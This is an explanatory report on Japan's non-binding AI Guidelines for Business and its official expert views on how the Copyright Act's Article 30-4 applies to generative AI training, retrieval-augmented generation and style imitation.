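# Japan's 2024 AI Guidelines for Business and its official views on generative AI and copyright

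## Why Japan issued two non-binding AI documents in early 2024

Japan issued two official documents on artificial intelligence in early 2024. The General Understanding on AI and Copyright, written by a panel of legal experts and dated 15 March, explains how existing copyright law applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, music or code in response to instructions. The AI Guidelines for Business, written by two ministries and dated 19 April, set out principles for companies that build, supply or use AI of any kind. Neither document is legally binding, but the reasons differ.

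The two ministries were the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs industrial policy, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), whose responsibilities include telecommunications. The Agency for Cultural Affairs handles copyright. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, the Legal Subcommittee of the Copyright Subdivision of the Cultural Council, the Agency's advisory body, wrote the General Understanding. The Japanese original, the Cultural Council's *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), lists thirteen members: eight academics, four practising lawyers and a judge from the intellectual property division of the Tokyo District Court.

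### A habit of soft law

Japan had favoured soft law for AI, meaning official guidance without legal force or penalties, since well before ChatGPT. In April 2016 it proposed principles for AI research and development at a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu. MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* listed eight, including safety, privacy and accountability. By July 2017 MIC's expert panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, had nine principles and had explained them in a text usually called the AI R&D Guidelines. MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) shows that the text's full title began with the word "Draft" and ended with "for International Discussions". The panel argued for soft law at that point mostly because AI services cross borders over networks. MIC therefore wanted non-binding guidance that developers,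 users and governments in many countries could share.

The 2017 text dealt with developers. The panel proposed a companion text because a system that keeps learning after release can change during use, as explained in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018). The AI Utilization Guidelines followed in August 2019. They encouraged firms that offer AI services or use AI in their own business to take precautions voluntarily, according to the summary in We Count's *Conference toward AI Network Society's AI Utilization Guidelines*.

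In March 2019, the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. These rest on three values: human dignity, a society in which people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being, and sustainability. They call on businesses to adopt and observe their own principles for developing and using AI, and businesses could refer to MIC's two sets of guidelines when doing so. The ministries later described the Social Principles as the foundation of all the earlier guidelines, although the R&D Guidelines predate the Social Principles by almost two years.

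METI supplied the practical guidance. Its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022, gave companies action goals and made-up examples of how a firm might meet them. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, treats this text as the point where Japan confirmed its soft-law approach. METI (2021), an earlier report on AI governance, had already considered non-binding company guidelines, international standards and binding rules across all sectors.

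METI's consultation on the Governance Guidelines drew only twelve comments. One commenter asked what a company gains by following guidelines without legal force and what it loses by ignoring them, and feared that without an answer, nobody would consult them. The ministry replied in *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022) that binding cross-sector regulation was not appropriate for the time being, because AI was still developing and its risks varied with use and design. It added that companies should still manage those risks so that they could get the most out of the technology.

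In the preface to their *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024), MIC and METI hoped that AI would help with problems such as a shrinking workforce. They were cautious about legislation because laws take time to draft and enforce while the technology moves quickly, and because rules that spell out detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations". They concluded that guidance should set goals and leave businesses to work towards them voluntarily.

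These reasons don't fully support the conclusion. Slow lawmaking and over-detailed duties are reasons to avoid a long rulebook, but a statute can also set broad goals and leave the detail to guidance. Japan passed a statute in 2025, the AI Promotion Act, although NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* notes that it too avoids direct penalties.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the Guidelines

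Work on both documents goes back to May 2023. Japan held the G7 presidency that year, and at the Hiroshima summit the leaders agreed to create the Hiroshima AI Process, a forum on the problems raised by generative AI. Officials were due to start work on 30 May (Komiya, 2023, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*, Reuters). Ministers met in September, a wider group met in Kyoto in October, and by December the G7 had a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which included guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems.

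At home, the AI Strategy Council, an expert panel led by the University of Tokyo engineer Matsuo Yutaka, finished its own paper on 26 May. *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* is enthusiastic about generative AI, which it compares to the internal combustion engine, but it also calls for "guardrails". It proposes that developers, providers and users first assess risks themselves. Where existing laws and guidelines already cover a risk, the government should make that known at once. It should consider new measures only where existing law might fail, taking into account what other countries are doing.

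Two of the council's points led to the 2024 documents. It called for a review of the existing guidelines in light of generative AI, and MIC and METI responded by merging theirs. It also listed copyright infringement as a risk, and the Legal Subcommittee later cited the Tentative Summary as one reason for taking up the subject. Both documents belong to the early steps in the council's order of work because they apply or update what Japan already had.

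For the merger, MIC again relied on an expert group called the Conference toward AI Network Society, under Sudo Osamu of Chuo University, and METI set up a new group under Watanabe Toshiya of the University of Tokyo, as METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024) records. The ministries also consulted about a hundred experts from companies, universities and civil society. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) shows how they reused the older material. The Social Principles, adjusted to match foreign texts such as the OECD's, became the opening statement of values. MIC's R&D and Utilization Guidelines went into the principles for all businesses and the additional points for each role. METI's Governance Guidelines provided the structure for the part on managing AI inside a company, and the results of the Hiroshima AI Process became an extra layer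 for advanced systems.

The public could comment on the draft from 20 January to 19 February 2024. MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024) reports 3,947 opinions. Individuals sent 3,506 and 47 organisations sent the other 441, according to MIC and METI's replies, *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方*. The organisations included Google, Fujitsu, SoftBank, the Recording Industry Association of Japan, magazine publishers and a federation for anime and film culture. The two expert groups discussed the results together on 14 March, and on 19 April the ministries presented version 1.0 to the AI Strategy Council and published it.

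### The copyright review

The Copyright Subdivision gave the Legal Subcommittee its task on 30 June 2023. The subcommittee met seven times, from 26 July 2023 to 29 February 2024, and heard from outside experts at its second and third meetings. It gathered complaints from three groups and tried to record all of them, including those that copyright law could not resolve.

Creators and performers objected that developers were training AI on their work without permission, sometimes from pirated copies. They expected AI to produce large amounts of infringing material, and they feared losing their livelihoods to output that imitated a style or a voice without copying any particular work. AI companies worried about liability for infringements that neither they nor their customers intended, and for malicious customers' use of their products. People who used AI feared infringing by accident and being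 publicly attacked even when they had done nothing unlawful. Some resented colleagues who scorned AI-assisted work as effortless, and some doubted that the law would protect what they had made.

The subcommittee opened its draft for comment from 23 January to 12 February 2024, so both consultations were open for those three weeks. The copyright draft drew 24,938 opinions, more than six times as many as the Guidelines. Ueno, a Waseda University professor who sat on the subcommittee, reports in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that only 73 came from organisations. The total is good evidence of how much copyright worried individuals, but it doesn't show how opinion divided. After the subcommittee's last meeting, the text went to the Copyright Subdivision on 19 March and to the full Cultural Council on 27 March. SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation that follows software law, reported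 that the Agency described the text as refining how to read the current Act.

### What copyright covers

The subcommittee insisted on starting from ordinary copyright law so that its views on AI would not contradict the rules for people who create without AI. Readers need to know three parts of that law to follow its reasoning.

Copyright protects creative expression but not ideas. The Copyright Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments in the literary, academic, artistic or musical domain. This excludes bare facts, commonplace phrases, theories and artistic styles, so an illustrator can hold copyright in a particular drawing but not in a way of drawing. The Cultural Council reasoned that ownership of ideas would restrict other people's freedom of expression and research, and that more works are created when anyone may use ideas. Imitation of style is one of creators'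 strongest complaints, but copyright does not ordinarily protect style.

The owner's rights also cover only certain acts, such as copying a work, transmitting it to the public or transferring copies. Reading or memorising a novel needs no permission. Machine learning differs because loading works into a computer can make copies. As Ueno points out, a company could infringe by making these copies even if it kept them in-house, unless an exception applied.

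The statute lists those exceptions one by one, including ones for private copying, quotation and teaching. Article 30-4, the most important for AI, allows uses that do not aim at enjoying what a work expresses. A developer in Japan therefore has to fit its copying within the wording of a particular article. American courts, by contrast, can excuse an unlicensed use under fair use, a general standard that they apply case by case. The Cultural Council's copyright experts considered a similar standard in 2017 but preferred a combination of provisions that would balance flexibility with clarity.

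### What "non-binding" means in each case

MIC and METI made a policy choice not to give the Guidelines legal force. The Guidelines set out expectations without penalties, so a company that disregards them breaks no law, although statutes on matters such as personal data and intellectual property still apply. The ministries warned that a business could lose opportunities and value if society found its efforts inadequate. This warning was about as close as they came to answering the 2021 commenter who had asked what a company loses by ignoring guidelines.

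The General Understanding interprets the Copyright Act, which is already binding. The Act sets rights and duties between private parties, and a court can order an infringer to stop or to pay damages. Deliberate infringement can also be a crime. But the subcommittee had no authority to decide what the Act means. In a field of administrative regulation, a ministry can announce the standard it will enforce, whereas judges interpret the Copyright Act case by case. The General Understanding is therefore the opinion of thirteen experts at one point in time, and a developer who ignores it runs the risk that a court will agree with it.

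On the last day of the consultation, eleven academics from several universities objected to the draft in *「AI と著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に対する意見* (Kaneko, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a comment posted by an institute at Meiji University. They thought that even an opinion could do harm, and that the draft went too far into questions on which lawyers disagreed or which no real dispute had yet raised. They argued that courts should determine the meaning of flexible provisions such as Article 30-4 in cases with actual facts.

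The academics cited as one example the draft's handling of technical measures that block the collection of training data. The subcommittee had reasoned that such a block suggested the owner might later sell a database for AI training, and that the exception might not apply because of this possible sale. Since infringement carries criminal penalties, the academics feared that such speculation by a public body would deter research and new forms of expression. They also expected people to treat the draft as the only officially approved interpretation, and asked for a prominent statement that it was not.

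The subcommittee did not dispute that interpretation belongs to the courts. It defended publishing its views on the grounds that there were hardly any rulings on generative AI, that rights holders and AI companies had not yet worked out guidelines among themselves, and that public anxiety was spreading along with the technology. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* later described the aim as addressing concerns "without waiting for court precedents to accumulate".

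JANE (2024), the Japan Association of New Economy's comment, called the draft extremely useful and expected it to make training data easier to collect and supply. This is some evidence against a general chilling effect, but JANE spoke for companies, and the academics were also worried about researchers and artists.

They got about half of what they asked for. A notice on the cover of the final text says that the document is not legally binding and gives no definitive legal assessment of any existing AI system. The text does not state that its interpretations lack official approval, and its closing chapter still includes a request that the Agency publicise them widely.

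The two documents refer to each other only in footnotes. The subcommittee's General Understanding, which deals only with copyright, mentions the Guidelines as work in progress elsewhere in government. The Guidelines, issued by MIC and METI, tell businesses to understand the intent of the subcommittee's discussions and describe those discussions as still under way, although the finished General Understanding is dated five weeks earlier. Both documents distinguish between AI developers, providers and users, but the Guidelines are for businesses and public bodies, while the General Understanding includes private individuals among users.

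The Agency for Cultural Affairs linked the two documents more clearly on 31 July 2024, when it released a checklist on AI and copyright, *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024). The Agency based the checklist on both documents and a Cabinet Office report on intellectual property, and referred readers with questions outside copyright to that report and the Guidelines.

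## How the AI Guidelines for Business work

The Guidelines have a main part and an appendix. The main part covers why businesses should manage the risks of AI and what they should do about them. The appendix covers how, with practice notes, hypothetical cases, a checklist and a worksheet that each company can adapt. MIC and METI have revised the text three times since April 2024, but their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) shows the same basic structure, three roles and ten principles.

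### Who the Guidelines are for

An AI developer builds AI systems or does research on AI. It collects data, trains models and checks that they work. An AI provider builds AI into a product, a service or a business process and supplies it to others, sometimes running it on their behalf. An AI business user uses AI in its own work. One company can have more than one role.

The ministries left out data providers, the companies and individuals who supply data for AI to learn from. They reasoned that businesses that develop, provide or use AI should be responsible for the data they hold. They also left out non-business users, a group that includes both people who use AI privately and people who are helped or harmed by AI without using it, such as a job applicant whom an employer screens with AI. Many of the duties on businesses exist to protect these people, but the Guidelines give them no way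 to enforce those duties.

### The ten principles

Each business should apply seven principles in its own work: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. It should also work with society on education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The ministries treat the human-centric principle, which includes respect for human rights, as the foundation for the rest. It contains one of their few flat prohibitions, which is that businesses should not develop, provide or use AI to manipulate people's decisions or emotions.

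MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025) defines safety as avoiding damage to people's lives, bodies, minds and property, and to the environment. Under the guidelines, a system should be accurate enough for its task and keep working when conditions vary. People should be able to control it, and how much control they need depends on how likely and how severe any violation of someone's rights could be. The business should analyse each risk, then avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it. It should also plan for emergencies and keep the system within its intended use.

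Transparency covers both checking a system and informing people about it. For checking, a business should keep logs of the system's training, inputs and outputs, as far as the volume of data allows. It should also tell the people affected that it is using AI, how it collected the data, how it trained and evaluated the system, and what the system can and cannot do. The ministries don't expect companies to publish algorithms or source code, and they accept trade secrecy as a reason for withholding some information.

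The ministries use "accountability" to mean taking factual and legal responsibility, and having the arrangements that make this possible. They put explaining decisions, which is often considered part of accountability, under transparency. Under the guidelines, a business should name a responsible person, make data and decisions traceable to their origin, and keep documents. It should also agree with its business partners, by contract or voluntary commitment, who is responsible for what.

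Phrases such as "to the reasonable extent" qualify many of these duties. Some qualification makes sense because a small firm can't log everything, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has fallen short.

### Extra duties for advanced AI

The ministries added twelve principles from the Hiroshima AI Process that apply to the most advanced systems, including the newest foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). The ministries set no threshold of computing power or ability, so a company has to judge whether the principles cover its system.

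The first eleven principles mostly concern developers. A developer should test its system before and after release, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. It should watch for misuse after release, publish the system's abilities and limits, share information about incidents, and protect the system against intruders and disloyal staff. Where technically feasible, it should also help people recognise AI-made content, for example through watermarks. The rest of the eleven concern safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. Providers and business users should follow these eleven only as far as they fit their role. Under the twelfth, everyone should promote responsible use, partly by improving their own and other people's understanding of AI.

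### Matching precautions to risk

Under the risk-based approach, a business first estimates the risk of its own use of AI in its field, based on the impact of a potential harm and its probability. It then takes precautions in proportion to that risk. The ministries reasoned that careless use could turn the public against AI, while excessive precautions could discourage its use or cancel out its benefits.

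The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and attaches legal duties to those uses. The Guidelines have no such legal categories, so a Japanese employer estimates the risk itself and decides how to respond.

For a long time the ministries did not explain how to make the estimate. The secretariat of MIC's AI governance study group acknowledged this gap in *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), a paper on how to update the Guidelines, and drafted two possible formulas:

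- risk = severity of one case × how widely the effects spread
- risk = loss from one accident × probability of that accident

The formula based on loss gives an expected cost that a company can compare with the price of a precaution. For example, a 2% chance of losing 10 million yen counts as 200,000 yen. But companies often can't estimate the probability or the loss. The formula based on severity leaves out probability, so companies can use it without estimating one, but this departs from the Guidelines' own definition of risk. The formula also covers social and ethical effects, although the secretariat admitted that the scoring is partly subjective.

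Neither formula appears in the ministries' list of changes for version 1.2, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). According to that list, the new appendix advises companies to rank their precautions by the size and likelihood of each risk, and to consider whether a precaution is feasible. It also refers them to the EU's list of high-risk uses as reading material, so they can use the EU's categories without taking on its duties.

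### The governance cycle

The ministries expect risks and public expectations to change too quickly for a fixed set of rules. They recommend agile governance, a cycle that a company's management should lead:

1. The business analyses the benefits and risks of the AI system over its whole life, how far the public accepts such systems, and how much experience it has with AI.
2. It decides whether to go ahead at all. If it does, it considers setting goals for its handling of AI, for example in a written policy.
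3. It designs a management system, meaning the people, procedures and checks needed to reach those goals, and puts it into operation. It explains the goals and its progress to outsiders.
4. It monitors whether these arrangements work, and improves them.
5. It repeats the analysis when technology, regulation or other outside conditions change, and revises the goals if necessary.

MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) breaks the cycle into more specific aims. During design, for instance, a company should measure how far an AI system departs from its goals, train the staff in charge and prepare for incidents. During evaluation, it should consider outside opinions. These matter because a company that sets its own goals can pass its own evaluation by choosing easy ones. The Guidelines recommend outside opinions but do not require an outside audit.

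### A hiring tool, from developer to employer

In a hypothetical case, a software company trains a model that scores job applications. A recruitment firm builds the model into an online service, and a retailer with 4,000 applicants a year subscribes to it.

The software company is the AI developer. It should handle the personal data in its training material lawfully, train on representative data and check the model for unfair bias. It should also keep records of its work and warn the recruitment firm that accuracy may change once the model is in use.

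The recruitment firm, as the AI provider, should consider whether the retailer's applicants differ from those the developer had in mind. It should also review the scores regularly for bias and make sure the screen layout doesn't push recruiters towards a particular decision. If it finds a problem in the model, it should ask the developer to re-examine the model.

The retailer, as the AI business user, goes through the governance cycle. It concludes that using AI to schedule interviews carries little risk, but that using it to score applicants could deny many people a job without their knowing why. It therefore lets the tool sort applications but not reject them, and sets a goal for the largest acceptable gap in scores between men and women. It puts a manager in charge and checks the gap every three months. When the recruitment firm updates the model, the retailer repeats its analysis.

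Applicants are non-business users. Under the Guidelines, the retailer should tell them that it is using AI to help assess them, and a person should make the judgement while guarding against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The retailer should also give an explanation if an applicant asks for one. If it refuses, the applicant can't use the Guidelines to compel an explanation and would have to find a right to one in another law, such as the law on personal data.

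### What the revisions changed

The ministries call the Guidelines a "living document". A METI official, Nagano Shiho, told companies in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* (2025) to expect one or two updates a year, with no fixed schedule. Version 1.01 came out on 22 November 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025. By version 1.1 the ministries had added newer material, such as the July 2024 copyright checklist, a September 2024 government guide to red-teaming, and the G7's new reporting framework for developers of advanced AI.

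Version 1.1 did not define AI agents, and its appendix mentioned their risks only in a footnote. Many expert panel members asked for more on agents. In version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, the ministries defined an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". They also defined physical AI, which senses its surroundings and acts on them through machinery, as a delivery robot does. They covered agentic AI, in which several agents work together, in a footnote and planned to return to its risks in later years.

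The list of changes sets out new precautions for agents. Providers should give an agent only the permissions it needs, limit the tools it can connect to and build in points where a person decides. Business users should check the record of the agent's actions. Developers should bear in mind that a language model's stated reasons are plausible text and not an account of how it reached its decision, so an auditor who relied on them could be misled.

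Some panel members wanted the ministries to go further. At a meeting on 5 March 2026, recorded in METI's *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026), they suggested naming concrete security measures such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment. They also asked for a basic position on where an agent's responsibility ends and a person's begins. The main part of version 1.2 kept its general call for reasonable security measures and added a footnote on technical guidelines that MIC drew up the same month. A separate METI group was studying civil liability for AI, and the secretariat planned to bring the group's results into the Guidelines.

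Version 1.2 also changed who counts as a developer. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) makes post-training part of the developer's role. Post-training means training a finished model further, often for a particular job or to bring its behaviour into line with human intentions. If the recruitment firm in the example fine-tuned the model on the retailer's past hiring decisions, it would be both developer and provider, and would take on the developer's duties to check training data and keep records. If it only connected the model to a store of documents to look up when answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it would remain a provider. The change to the developer's role probably has the widest practical effect of the revisions, because a firm can adapt a model without thinking of itself as an AI developer.

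Version 1.2 softened the wording for developers of advanced AI systems, who are "encouraged to refer to" the Hiroshima code of conduct. The English translation of version 1.1 said they "should comply with" it. The ministries listed this as a change in the documents they cite, and it has no legal effect because both versions are voluntary. They also moved the full code into the main part of the guidelines, including its passages on weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

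### Beside the AI Promotion Act

Japan promulgated the AI Promotion Act in June 2025, and it took full effect that September. On 19 December 2025 the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted a guideline on the proper conduct of AI research, development and use, under Article 13 of the Act. It encourages voluntary efforts by everyone involved with AI, a wider group than the businesses that MIC and METI's guidelines address.

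The ministries did not turn the Guidelines into rules under the Act. Version 1.2 cites the Act as background and the December guideline in a footnote. Companies now have two voluntary texts to consider. Only the December guideline is based on a statute, but the Guidelines offer much more practical help, with separate advice for each role and a checklist.

### How many companies use the Guidelines

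The best available figures on awareness and use of the Guidelines come from a survey that the study group's secretariat reported in December 2025. It covered member companies of five industry associations, including the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association, and ran from 16 to 31 October. Of those who replied, 81% knew of the Guidelines and 46% used them. The secretariat gave these percentages without the number of respondents.

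Companies in such associations are likely to know more about AI policy than Japanese companies in general, so the national figures are probably lower. "Use" could also mean as little as sharing the Guidelines internally as a reference, which was all that 30 responses reported. The most common answer, with 41 responses, was that the company had written or updated internal rules in light of the Guidelines. Ten mentioned contracts or other agreements with outside parties or other departments. Many of these companies consult the Guidelines, but the survey does not show how many meet them.

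The Hiroshima reporting framework gives a narrower view. The G7 agreed on it in December 2024, and it has operated since February 2025. Developers of advanced AI voluntarily report how they follow the code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese companies. Participants said that reporting had improved coordination between their teams and helped them compare themselves with international standards. These are the impressions of organisations that chose to take part, and publication does not mean that anyone has checked their answers.

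Businesses and panel members told the secretariat that the guidelines were little used because the text was too long, hard to search and vague, with words like "appropriate" where they wanted instructions. One of them compared it to a reference manual, when readers needed a procedure. METI responded with a short user guide and MIC with a chatbot, both due by the end of March 2026.

The main criticism of the Guidelines is that nothing enforces them, and those tools don't change that. One commenter noted that compliance depends entirely on companies' goodwill and proposed giving some benefit to those that comply. The secretariat suggested an award for best practice. Otherwise, the ministries still rely on the warning about reputation and the argument for flexibility that they made in 2024. The speaker who opened METI's March 2026 meeting claimed that Japan's approach was attracting worldwide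 attention because it combines transparency and accountability with innovation.

The reputation argument is strongest where customers can see what a company does. It is weak in a case like the hiring tool, where a rejected applicant may never learn that AI was involved unless the employer follows the Guidelines. Contracts and government purchasing may do more, provided buyers care enough to ask for safeguards. If the retailer made the recruitment firm promise regular bias checks, that promise would be enforceable even though the Guidelines are not. The Digital Agency took the Guidelines into account in its May 2025 rules on how ministries buy and use generative AI.

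## When AI training falls inside or outside Article 30-4

Article 30-4, the exception that AI developers rely on, began as a narrower exception for data analysis, Article 47-7, which Japan passed in 2009, before any other country, according to Ueno. Article 47-7 let people copy and adapt works to analyse them by computer. It did not cover databases compiled for data analysts, who could otherwise have copied them without paying.

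The Diet broadened the exception in 2018 by replacing it with Article 30-4, which took effect on 1 January 2019. Data analysis became one example of a wider category of uses that do not aim at enjoying what a work expresses. Other examples are reverse engineering software and copying a painting to test a new printer. The General Understanding explains that copyright lets owners charge people who want the intellectual or emotional satisfaction that a work offers. Someone testing a printer isn't seeking that satisfaction, so the owner doesn't normally lose a sale.

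Article 30-4 lets people use a work "in any way" on three conditions. The user must not aim to enjoy the work's expression or to let others enjoy it, which is called an enjoyment purpose. The use must stay within "the extent considered necessary". Under the proviso, it must also not "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the work's type and purpose and the way it is used.

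The necessity condition rarely limits AI developers. Deep learning requires a great deal of data, and the subcommittee concluded that copying many works does not by itself exceed what is necessary. Most of the debate is about the other two conditions.

The exception is broad by international standards. Britain's equivalent covers only non-commercial analysis, and EU law requires lawful access to the material. Singapore allows commercial analysis but excludes anyone who has bypassed a paywall. Ota and Sasaki (2025), lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, compare these laws in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* and find none of these limits in Article 30-4. Ueno has called Japan a "Paradise for Machine learning", while stressing that the exception covers training and does not excuse infringing output.

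### What counts as an enjoyment purpose

Ordinary training passes the first test because the statute lists data analysis as a typical non-enjoyment use. For example, a developer who copies a million novels to extract statistical patterns from their language is not copying them to enjoy their content.

A developer may copy works for several purposes at once. In the subcommittee's view, the exception does not apply if any of those purposes is enjoyment, even if the main one is analysis. The enjoyment must be of the works being copied. If a developer wants to enjoy the pictures the finished model makes, the exception still applies, provided the aim isn't to enjoy the training works through those pictures.

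Training most clearly falls outside Article 30-4 when a developer deliberately overfits a model, training it so closely on certain examples that it reproduces them. If the developer does this to make the model output all or part of a work's original expression, the training has an enjoyment purpose as well as an analytical one.

Fine-tuning on a few works by one creator is harder to judge. Techniques such as LoRA can adapt an existing model with a small data set, which strongly influences the output. In the subcommittee's view, the answer depends on whether the developer wants output in which people can directly perceive the original expression of the training works. If the developer wants only to imitate the creator's general style, the exception still applies, because copyright doesn't protect style.

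The subcommittee warned, however, that the works in a small collection by one person may share protected expression as well as a style. For example, an illustrator might have drawn the same fox in the same patched coat forty times. Someone who fine-tunes a model on those drawings to generate more pictures of that fox probably intends to reproduce protected expression, while someone who only wants landscapes with similar colours and brushwork probably doesn't.

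Because a developer's purpose is hard to prove, a model's outputs can serve as evidence of it. Courts would consider the circumstances as well as the developer's own account, and would assess the purpose at the time the developer copied the works. A few outputs that reproduce training works would not normally show that the developer had an enjoyment purpose at that time, but if such outputs occur "remarkably" often, that can be one factor in inferring it.

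The word "remarkably" was added to the final text because of Ueno's objection to the December 2023 draft. Ueno said businesses might think they would lose the exception unless they prevented frequent overlaps. The final text also protects developers whose users cause the overlaps by deliberately asking for copies. Some members thought that effective technical measures against infringing output could be evidence in the developer's favour.

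Echi Yasuyuki, a copyright scholar, and Takabe Makiko, who spoke at the Copyright Subdivision's meeting in March 2024, disagree that purposes can coexist in this way. They have argued that data analysis is always a non-enjoyment use because the statute lists it as an example of one. In response, Ueno points to Article 47-5, another exception from the 2018 reform, which also covers data analysis but allows small amounts of the analysed works to appear in the results. If Article 30-4 already covered every analysis, including analysis meant to reproduce works, the limits in Article 47-5 would have much less effect.

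The disagreement affects when a copyright owner can act. Ota and Sasaki report that another lawyer, Matsushita, thinks owners lose nothing under a broad reading of Article 30-4 because they can still sue over infringing output. They also report that most commentators want remedies at the training stage against models that can reproduce particular works in bulk. The majority has a practical point, since an owner may never see most of what a model produces. Still, Echi and Takabe's reading fits the wording of Article 30-4, read alone, at least as well.

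### Retrieval-augmented generation

The operator of a RAG system often starts by building a searchable database of documents. The operator typically converts the documents into vectors, which are lists of numbers that let a computer find passages with related meanings. This can involve copying the documents even if nobody trains a model on them.

The subcommittee applied the same test of purpose to this copying. Article 30-4 can cover the database if the operator doesn't intend the answers to contain original expression from the documents. For example, an engineering firm could build a tool that uses trade journals to report a valve's failure rate without repeating their wording. Article 30-4 doesn't apply if the operator builds the database so that answers will repeat all or part of the documents' original expression.

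The operator may then be able to rely on Article 47-5, which lets services that search for information or analyse data show parts of existing works along with their results. The use must be incidental to the search or analysis. It must also be minor, judged by factors such as the share of the work shown, the amount shown and the precision of the display. Article 47-5 can also cover preparatory copying, including building the vector database.

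Ueno gives two examples from earlier commentary on the provision. A plagiarism checker may display the passages that match a student's essay, and a medical service may recommend a treatment and show part of the case reports behind its recommendation. In both, the user mainly wants the finding, and the extract supports it. An AI news service that supplies most of an article would have a much weaker case, because readers could read its answer instead of the article. A service that goes beyond minor use, or whose main purpose is to deliver the expression itself, generally needs permission.

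Neither the article nor the subcommittee set a percentage or word limit, so an operator can't be sure in advance whether, for example, three sentences from a ten-sentence news item would count as minor.

### Style imitation and the owner's market

The proviso matters only if a use passes the enjoyment test. The subcommittee would then ask whether the use conflicts with the owner's market for the work or obstructs a potential future market. Changes in technology and in how people use works can affect the answer.

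The most disputed case is a model trained on one creator's works that produces large quantities of material in the same style. None of the output copies protected expression, but customers buy it instead of commissioning the creator. Most members thought the proviso did not cover this loss. They accepted that AI output might replace demand for the creator's work, but reasoned that copyright does not protect creators against competition from material that shares only ideas with their work.

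A minority thought the proviso could apply. They argued that the "interests of the copyright owner" need not be limited to losses from infringement, so lost demand might count even if no output infringes. The final text attributes this view to "a certain number" of opinions. According to Ueno, this is the only place where the subcommittee put a dissenting view in the main text instead of a footnote, and it did so after repeated redrafting.

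Ueno, who sided with the majority, makes three arguments:

- Copyright does not protect the interest at stake, so the developer can hardly have prejudiced it "unreasonably".
- Everyone agrees that Article 30-4 covers reverse engineering. If a programmer studies a rival's software and uses its unprotected algorithms in a competing product, the rival may lose money, yet it would be odd to apply the proviso for that reason.
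- A broad proviso could discourage developers from making specialised models.

The first argument largely relies on a premise the minority disputes, that the proviso protects only interests that an infringement claim would protect. The comparison with reverse engineering is stronger, because the minority would have to explain why lost sales count against an image model but not against a competing program. Even on the majority view, creators might have a claim outside copyright if someone deliberately or carelessly harmed their business or personal interests through mass imitation.

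Lawyers also disagree about how far the proviso extends. The 2009 exception excluded only databases made for analysts. Ueno argues that the 2018 reform was meant to expand the exception, and that copying that was lawful before the reform should remain lawful. An upper house committee resolution from May 2018 supports this view. Echi disagrees, and the current wording does not mention databases. The subcommittee left the question to be decided case by case and concentrated on databases, the one undisputed example.

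### A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers

Suppose a newspaper publishes its articles on a website. The site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should stay away from, names several AI companies' crawlers. The newspaper also sells access to an API through which customers' computers can download its articles in a form ready for data analysis. A developer ignores the robots.txt file, copies most of the site and trains a model on it.

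The newspaper's objection doesn't take the copying outside Article 30-4. The subcommittee reasoned that copyright exceptions exist to let people use works without the owner's consent, so letting an owner cancel an exception by objecting would in effect restore the need for consent. The newspaper may block crawlers, but blocking them doesn't on its own take the copying outside the article either.

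Since 2019 the Agency for Cultural Affairs had given one example of a use that the proviso excludes: copying a database that is on sale in a form ready for analysis. The subcommittee applied this example to online services. If a developer collects material from a public website to avoid paying for an API that offers the same material, it may have copied a protected part of the database and lost the exception.

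The newspaper might succeed even if its database were not yet on sale. A court could infer a planned sale from the block on crawlers together with other facts, such as a history of making or licensing similar databases. Bypassing the block to copy large amounts of the site could then obstruct the database's future market. Blocking several major AI crawlers can support the inference, even if the newspaper has not blocked them all. The subcommittee cited the New York Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian as publishers that both blocked AI crawlers and offered licences for data analysis.

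Some members opposed this extension to future sales. They doubted that bypassing a block would always harm a database's market, or that the proviso should apply even if it did. The academics who commented on the draft had objected that the reasoning behind the extension was speculative.

Any infringement under this argument concerns the database, not the individual articles. Ueno pressed for wording to make this clear, and the subcommittee added it at the final stage. A database has its own copyright if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. For a newspaper, that could include choosing which events to cover. The developer infringes that copyright only if it copies enough articles to reproduce the creative selection. Copying forty football reports from an archive of half a million articles probably wouldn't be enough.

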